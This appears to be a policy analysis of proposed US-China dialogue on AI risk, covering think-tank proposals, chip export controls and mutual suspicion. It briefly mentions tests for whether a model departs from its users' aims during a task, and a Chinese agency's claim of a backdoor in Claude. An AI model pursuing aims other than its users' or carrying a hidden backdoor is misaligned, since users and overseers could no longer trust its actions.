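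Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, would limit cooperation to safety. At a public meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, he proposed "safe zones" in which Chinese and American researchers could develop safety technology together. The two countries would also recognise each other's standards and share systems for monitoring risk, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). This is more selective than Lu and Cai's proposal, but some safety research has the same problem, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful as a product or a weapon.

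Cai Cuihong wants common ways to find out whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or departs from its users' aims while carrying out a task. Sharing such tests also carries risk, because a thorough test for help with biological weapons has to specify what dangerous help looks like, and that information could be useful to an attacker. Cai would address this by agreeing on standards for the tests while keeping sensitive biological data at home.

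Warnings about flaws in models raise a similar difficulty. If a Chinese agency told its American counterpart about a serious flaw before fixing it, American hackers could exploit the flaw. The agency might prefer to wait until the flaw was fixed, when the warning would be less useful. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested beginning with "selective sharing", with officials discussing limited information about incidents, including facts already public. That would protect secrets and at least let the two sides practise using the channel before an emergency.

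### Suspicion of American motives

Some Chinese supporters of the talks suspected that Washington had aims beyond safety. In a Fudan commentary of May 2026, the research assistants Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi examined Bessent's remarks during the Beijing summit. He argued that the United States could discuss AI with China because the United States was in the lead. He also said, in an interview reported by Reuters, that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Zhang, Yu and Li read this as an ambition to write the rules for everyone. They also noted that his emphasis on non-state actors moved the conversation away from military rivalry between the two governments.

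Bessent's words are good evidence that he wanted American rules to spread, but he could also have sincerely feared that terrorists would misuse AI. The Fudan paper seems to accept this, since it concludes that China shares the interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists and should continue the dialogue.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, when asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Sun likewise denies that he is proposing a "G2" in which two powers decide for everyone else.

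Lu and Cai openly advise China to seek a new "normative advantage" (规范优势), meaning more influence over what other countries regard as proper rules. They recommend doing this by offering inclusive, practical proposals for governing AI while continuing to build up its own technology. American readers could be suspicious of this advice, as the Fudan authors were of Bessent's statement.

### Whether the cooperative language was meant for foreigners

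A Chinese version of Xiao's May essay appeared in the CISS collection a month later. Comparing the two versions directly tests whether Chinese scholars write about cooperation to reassure foreigners and tell Chinese readers something else.

The two versions make the same case for cooperation in almost the same order. Both criticise Washington for treating AI mainly as a contest, and both warn that seeing China only as a rival leaves less room to deal with shared dangers. The Chinese version is no harsher about the United States. The recommendations are nearly identical, except that the English version proposes building trust over "military AI and cyber stability" and the Chinese version leaves out cyber stability. The Chinese version also omits biological research from an early list of cross-border dangers, but gives it a full paragraph later.

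Sun's essay also exists in both languages, and the Chinese version is slightly more ambitious. In English, he wants to make the understanding on nuclear weapons multilateral. In Chinese, he wants multilateral rules that are "more inclusive and binding" (更具包容性和约束力) and says the principle might extend to conventional strategic weapons. If the cooperative language were only for show, the Chinese version would more likely be the weaker one.

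Other proposals were addressed to Chinese readers. Cai Cuihong spoke to a Chinese news site, and Lu and Cai Yue published in a Chinese academic journal. Lu and Cai Yue's article is especially useful evidence because they were plainly not advertising a new official policy. They submitted it in July 2025 and revised it in September, when the official AI talks had lapsed. They thought cooperation between the governments would be extremely hard to achieve and put more hope in scholars and companies, though they were too pessimistic about the governments' willingness to talk.

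These comparisons are evidence against the charge that the analysts said one thing abroad and the opposite at home. They are weaker evidence of what the analysts privately believed, because recommending dialogue was safe in either language. Lu and Cai could cite Xi's agreements with Biden in support. Tsinghua CISS's *Sun Chenghao Participates in the 6th Hong Kong U.S.-China Forum* (2025) recorded Sun making some of the same proposals that November, just after Xi and Trump had met in Busan. According to Sun, both sides had promised at that meeting to pursue cooperation on AI. Xi had agreed to new government talks by the time the Chinese versions of Xiao's and Sun's essays came out.

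Beijing expects think tanks to keep to the official position abroad, so Xiao took more of a risk by pointing out in English that Beijing had no clear public agenda for those talks.

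## Whether the chip rules had to ease before AI talks could work

Several of the Chinese analysts who wanted talks on AI risk also thought that Washington was trying to hold back Chinese AI. They could have connected the two subjects in any of three ways:

- Talks can work only if the United States first relaxes its chip controls.
- Talks can go on while the controls stay in place, but new restrictions damage them.
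- The two governments should keep AI risk and chips apart.

None of the Chinese analysts discussed here publicly made easing the controls a condition for talks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua clearly held that it is new restrictions that damage the talks, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan came closest to treating the controls and the talks as separate subjects.

### Relief as a condition

At the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure", while the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. Keaten and Chan reported both complaints in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). The Chinese delegation protested at the talks rather than refusing to attend until Washington made concessions.

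Four months earlier, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua had proposed putting the controls on the agenda, in an article translated in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Their list of possible areas for cooperation included fighting crime and comparing ways to identify AI-generated video, and ended with avoiding the "misuse of export control tools" to disrupt the AI supply chain. They did not say which controls counted as misuse, so an American official could have accepted the principle without changing any controls.

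After the Beijing summit of May 2026, three research assistants at Fudan CGAIG came closest to demanding that Washington ease the chip rules. They called chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, which could mean that Washington had to ease the rules to prove it was serious. However, they expected gradual technical consultations rather than a comprehensive relaxation, and wanted the dialogue to continue anyway.

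Chips are also a less clear test of sincerity than these scholars suggest. Washington had reportedly approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to". The Fudan authors blamed the American conditions, especially the requirement to test the chips in the United States, where Chinese buyers feared someone might tamper with them. Each government could therefore cite the undelivered chips as evidence that the other was insincere.

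After the summit, Chinese analysts had a good reason not to set conditions, because Xi had already agreed to talks. Their earlier writing is better evidence of whether they thought the chip rules had to ease first. Two weeks after the Geneva meeting, *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang 2024) called for regular dialogue. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji, though harsh critics of American policy, proposed their AI hotline in October 2025, when the official talks had lapsed.

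Clearer evidence also comes from CASS and CICIR by 2026. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Zhao Hai of CASS called at Davos in January 2026 for the official AI dialogue to resume. On 13 May, CICIR published an essay arguing that only China and the United States could get other countries to agree on an effective way to govern AI. The newsletter mentions no demand for chip relief from either Zhao or CICIR. Its summaries are short, but such a demand would have been important enough to include.

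### New restrictions as an obstacle

*China-U.S. AI Dialogue More Relevant than Ever* (Yuan, 2024) treated the controls as a complication for AI talks, along with American accusations of election interference and uncertainty about the next president. Yuan, of the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, accused Washington of stepping up its "repression" of Chinese AI through tighter chip controls, a longer Entity List and limits on investment. Yuan still wanted the talks, partly so that the two governments could explain their concerns and keep AI from becoming a new source of tension. On that view, the chip dispute is also a reason to hold talks.

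In September 2026, Xiao asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before official AI talks, and to stop describing every development in AI as part of a strategic rivalry. Xiao did not ask them to lift any existing rule. Experts already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings, Xiao argued, so the main obstacles are political. Official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence, which new restrictions just before a meeting would weaken.

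Xiao had seen several hostile measures that summer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was nearly as capable as the best American models, and Bessent, the US treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards. The US government restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on security grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Xiao feared that a cycle of these measures would undermine the dialogue, but later that month the two governments held their first AI talks since 2024 and agreed to make them regular.

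A harder test came in November, when the Commerce Department released its rule on remote computing within days of Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, exactly what Xiao had asked governments not to do. Bessent nevertheless said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, this agreement was broader than the one of November 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

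The 2024 agreement also came while the chip controls were in force. In January of that year, Wang and Zhu had thought the major AI powers were unlikely to agree soon on AI arms control. They noted that the United States had just removed a passage on human control of nuclear launches from its declaration on military AI. Ten months later, Xi and Biden agreed on the principle of human control of nuclear launches, and within weeks the Biden administration issued its last large package of chip controls.

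These two agreements are good evidence that the governments can agree on a principle without any easing of the controls. They are weaker evidence against Xiao, who was thinking of work that takes months of contact between specialists, such as comparing ways of testing models. New restrictions could slow that work even if the two presidents could still announce agreements.

Xiao does not say how long before a meeting the governments should hold back. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and officials now also plan a regular dialogue, so almost any new rule would come shortly before some meeting. If taken strictly, Xiao's request would amount to the "standstill" that the trade specialist Cui Fan proposed for export controls, under which neither side would add restrictions during negotiations. Washington would give up a lot, including the ability to close gaps in its rules quickly.

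In Pekingnology's *Beijing’s new language for managing competition with the U.S* (2026), a translated interview, Jia Min of the Shanghai Development Research Foundation welcomes China's new willingness to describe its relations with the United States as competition kept within limits. He thinks competition can stay healthy if both sides avoid "vicious competition", which for him includes trade barriers and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of one country's laws against conduct abroad. The American rules on chips made in foreign factories seem to fit that definition. By Jia's standard the existing controls are already a problem, but he is discussing the whole relationship and does not make their removal a condition for AI talks.

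### Keeping the subjects apart

Cai Cuihong expects little cooperation on advanced chips soon. In the August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai said that chips and computing power remain scarce and strategically important, whereas knowledge of how to build large models spreads easily. Cai expects the two countries to keep competing over chips and computing power even if they cooperate on accidents or faked videos.

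Cai had already written in a May essay, *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), that the United States was unlikely to loosen its control of key technologies, and that admitting this was the "necessary starting point" for cooperation. If Cai is right, waiting for the chip rules to ease could delay talks for years. But Cai was judging what the two governments could achieve, and did not say that diplomats should refuse to trade chip relief for safety commitments.

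Sun Chenghao's proposals would, in practice, separate chip controls from AI talks. At a forum in Stockholm in June 2026, he suggested one channel for fraud and attacks on infrastructure, another for jobs and education, and a third for military AI, according to CISS's *Sun Chenghao Attends the 33rd Stockholm China Forum* (2026). He mentioned chips only when describing the competition. If different officials ran each channel, a dispute over chips would be less likely to interrupt talks about nuclear weapons.

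Xiao and Sun also discussed the connection on a podcast with Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan and the industrial policy researcher Gu Dengchen. The show notes for CISS's *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026) list a segment of about two and a half minutes on shared AI risks "under the shadow of chip export controls". The heading suggests the speakers thought the controls affected the talks, but the notes list only topics and times, so they do not show whether anyone wanted the controls to ease first. The notes for another CISS episode describe competition and cooperation as "not antagonistic", a phrase that Xiao and Cai could both accept.

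The two governments have discussed AI and trade together. Their September trade consultations included the AI dialogue as well as tariff cuts and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement, Global Times reported. Bessent has led the US trade negotiations and spoken for the government on the AI talks. Negotiators who handle both subjects can offer chip relief in return for a safety promise, but they can also delay an agreement on AI accidents over a tariff dispute.

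### Why expect good faith from Washington

An analyst who believes that the chip rules are containment has some explaining to do when recommending talks. None of the analysts sets out the difficulty in full, but it follows from claims that several of them make:

1. The United States wants to hold back China, or at least Chinese AI.
2. A government with that aim will use its dealings with China to pursue it.
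3. In talks on AI risk, China would share information, discuss how to test its models and rely on American warnings.
4. China should therefore expect the Americans to exploit the talks, and cannot count on their good faith.

The argument applies even if the controls are only selective suppression rather than comprehensive containment. It may then be even stronger, because a government that mainly wanted to hold back Chinese AI would be especially tempted to use AI talks to do so. The difficulty largely disappears only if the rules are a targeted security measure, and none of the mainland authors believes they are.

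The analysts in effect reject the second premise. Some dangers cross borders, and a government can want its rival to fall behind without wanting terrorists to obtain a powerful model. Sun suggests that China and the United States think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Cai's criteria for choosing subjects would also keep each side's most sensitive technology out of the talks. Such cooperation depends on overlapping interests, so China would not have to believe that the United States wished it well.

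In the May essay, Cai also argues that the rivalry itself makes cooperation more urgent, because the harder each side seeks safety through technological advantage, the less safe both may become without shared guardrails. If so, American efforts to stay ahead are a reason for China to seek talks.

This reply is convincing for emergency contacts, since neither country gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is less so for safety tests, which can also affect who sells AI to whom. Cai writes that China cannot accept one country's test results as an international standard, and that safety evaluation must not become an excuse to inspect a model's weights or training data. Even a correct American finding that a Chinese model was dangerous could send customers to American companies. The same problem arose in reverse when the Chinese report about Claude led a large Chinese company to stop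 using an American product.

Suspicion could also affect how officials interpret a warning. Lu and Cai Yue read the resumption of Nvidia's H20 sales as a tactic within a blockade. An official who thought the same way might take an American alert about a flaw in a Chinese model as an attempt to damage the company that made it. If the subjects of the talks are limited, the two sides need less trust, but they still have to believe some of what they tell each other.

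The largest gap concerns the race to build more powerful models. Cai sees the pursuit of advantage as a source of danger, but does not expect the two countries to cooperate soon on chips or the core capabilities of models. The cooperation Cai considers possible would help them deal with accidents and misuse while the race continued. To slow the race, they would probably have to agree to limit the models or the computing power used to train them. Any such limit would affect who was ahead, so the two governments could not stick to measures that favored neither side.

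### The argument that an American lead makes talks possible

Bessent thinks the talks depend on the United States staying ahead. During the Beijing summit, he told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails, Lawder reported for Reuters. He doubted the talks would be the same if China had such a lead, according to Domino Theory. In November he was still saying that the two countries would compete on AI while working together to reduce its risks, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* records.

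Bessent's claim is hard to test because China has never led in the most advanced models. The United States was also ahead during the two years without official talks, so a lead alone is not enough to bring talks about. Bessent also did not say how much of the lead comes from export controls. A government could agree with him and still sell China older chips, as the Trump administration did.

Other Americans explicitly made the connection to chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, wanted both narrow safety talks and tighter controls to widen the US lead as far as possible. The United States could then, in his view, write the AI regulations it thought best and press China to adopt them. Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe, and that both governments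 might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Unlike Bessent's remarks, Anthropic's argument explains how a lead could improve safety. The leader could slow down without being overtaken, but the argument gives less reason to expect the follower to slow down too. A Chinese company that is a year behind may cut its safety testing to catch up, and tighter controls could give it more reason to hurry.

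The American consultant Paul Triolo objected that Anthropic had not explained how closer cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic effects of harsher controls. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that Washington consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and pointed out that China had built powerful AI despite them. Mallaby was more willing than the Chinese analysts to link easing the controls to AI safety, but he proposed easing them in exchange for a pact, not as a condition for opening talks.

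The Fudan research assistants responded directly to Bessent by questioning the size of the US lead. By their figures, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March 2026. They also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". Bessent was referring to more recent developments, having described a "step change" in the power of one model the previous month, so the March figure may understate the lead at the time of the summit. It still weakens his argument, because his reason for the talks depended on the US lead, and a lead of a few months could disappear.

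In an interview published a week after Bessent's, Jia Min rejects the attitude behind his claim without mentioning him. Jia calls it arrogance to believe that Chinese technology can only ever follow America's.

Cai's essay came out on the same day as Bessent's interview, so it is not a reply, but it conflicts with McGuire's plan on an important point. Cai writes that China will not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessment and compliance systems that the United States defines alone. If Cai is right about Beijing, a longer American lead would give Washington more time to write its own rules but would not make China more willing to adopt them.
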